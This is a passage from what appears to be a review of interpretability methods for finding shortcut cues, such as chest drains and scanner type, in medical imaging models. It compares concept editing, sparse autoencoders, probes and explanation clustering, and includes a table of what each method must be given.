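A successful correction doesn't prove that the edited concept caused the original mistake, because the algorithm was given the right diagnosis and searched until it found an edit that produced it. Retraining is a fairer test, but the gain is small. The evidence that the method can find shortcuts comes only from selected cases.

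A concept layer also can't show a shortcut that is missing from its list of concepts. Păduraru and colleagues point out that the layer can learn shortcuts of its own. For example, a score for "solid parts" might partly respond to the ultrasound machine, and readers couldn't tell this from its name.

Edits are less predictable in models without a concept layer. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* tested how strengthening or weakening dictionary entries affects written X-ray reports. Unrelated parts of the reports often changed more than the intended concept did, and some reports gained or lost findings.

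### What each method must be told

| Method | What the user must supply | What it can find without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores, tested by Adebayo and colleagues | Examples of the suspected cue | Nothing beyond the concepts supplied |
| Classifier of explanations, Cardozo and colleagues | Many models with and without the shortcut | Whether another model has the same shortcut |
| Grouping explanations, Pahde and colleagues | An expert to judge the groups | Cues that make some images or features stand out |
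| Word search, Janizek and colleagues | A long word list and a text-image model | Cues with a name that the text-image model recognises |
| Probe weights, Păduraru and colleagues | A backbone with a text encoder, and captions | Objects and scenes that the captions mention |
| Masking entries, Witte and colleagues | Images labelled by scanner | Which dictionary entries differ between the scanners |
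| Editing inputs, Kendiukhov | Inputs that can change separately | Reliance on any of those inputs |
| Concept editing, Thapa and colleagues | A concept list and correct diagnoses | Which listed concepts change the diagnosis |

Even known shortcuts are hard to test if the labels are wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, used linear probes at 17 depths of a chest X-ray backbone to study shortcuts from drains and scanners. Of five images they inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but contained a drain. Their results suggest that reliance on drains appears in later layers, and reliance on the scanner may appear earlier. The depth at which a shortcut appears might therefore hint at whether an unknown cue is a small object or a pattern spread over the whole image. But the scanner result is very uncertain, because one of the two scanners had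 only four positive cases in the test set.

The hardest shortcut to find would be a faint pattern across the whole image, with no name and no record of which images contain it. Word lists and concept lists would leave it out, and EXPOSE would have no labels to compare. Grouping explanations might reveal it, as it did for brightness, but an expert would still have to recognise what the images have in common. A test at a new hospital could show that accuracy falls when the pattern is absent, even if no tool can identify it.
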